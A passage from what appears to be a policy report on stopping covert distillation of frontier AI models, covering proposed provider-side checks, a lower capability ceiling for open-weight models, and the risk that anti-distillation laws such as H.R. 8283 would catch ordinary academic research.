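| Registration of resellers, with each country responsible for those on its territory | Inference |
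| Hidden reasoning for customers who haven't passed a check | Inference |
| Request logs that inspectors can search, with limits to protect customers' privacy | Inference |
| A declaration of where the training text came from, for every reported run | Inference |

Most of these terms would have to bind all the leading providers, because distillers would otherwise switch to whichever one had the weakest checks. A government that runs a covert project could vouch for its own front companies, so the provider or an international body would also need the right to question customers and refuse them service.

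A lower ceiling for open-weight models could delay a slow covert project if customer checks worked well. Suppose the rules allow models behind an API to reach level 2 but open-weight models to reach only level 1. If the checks kept the project away from the stronger models entirely, it would reach level 3 after 27.5 years instead of 19.5. If the checks failed, the lower ceiling would not delay the project.

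It would also conflict with current American policy goals. The House committees want the United States to build open-weight models that can compete with China's, so that American companies have an alternative. Such models would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but they would also give a covert project better teacher models.

### Rules that are too narrow or too broad

Toner warns that a policy aimed only at distillation could easily do more harm than good. It might restrict how American companies can sell their products, or take staff away from more important work such as detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. She prefers measures such as information sharing and better monitoring for misuse, which help against several threats. Shared monitoring under an agreement similarly might reveal both distillation and forbidden research.

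Lambert worries that broad rules could also catch lawful research. Academics routinely train models on the outputs of commercial ones, and companies generally tolerate this if the result doesn't compete with their products. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) criticizes H.R. 8283 for defining extraction largely by violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms, so a company could make an ordinary experiment count as an "attack" by changing them.

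The bill's penalties target foreign entities, so it would mostly affect American researchers indirectly, for example if cloud companies refused work that looked risky. A criminal law could affect researchers directly, and in 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, recommended that Congress criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service.

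The AI Cyber Defense Act would require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary exchange between open models. The definition could focus on deception, such as false identities and disguised locations. That would protect most academic work and uses such as Thinking Machines' training on Kimi's outputs. But a covert project that bought its answers through genuine companies, under their real names, could fall outside the definition unless the law also required customers to disclose whom they were buying for.
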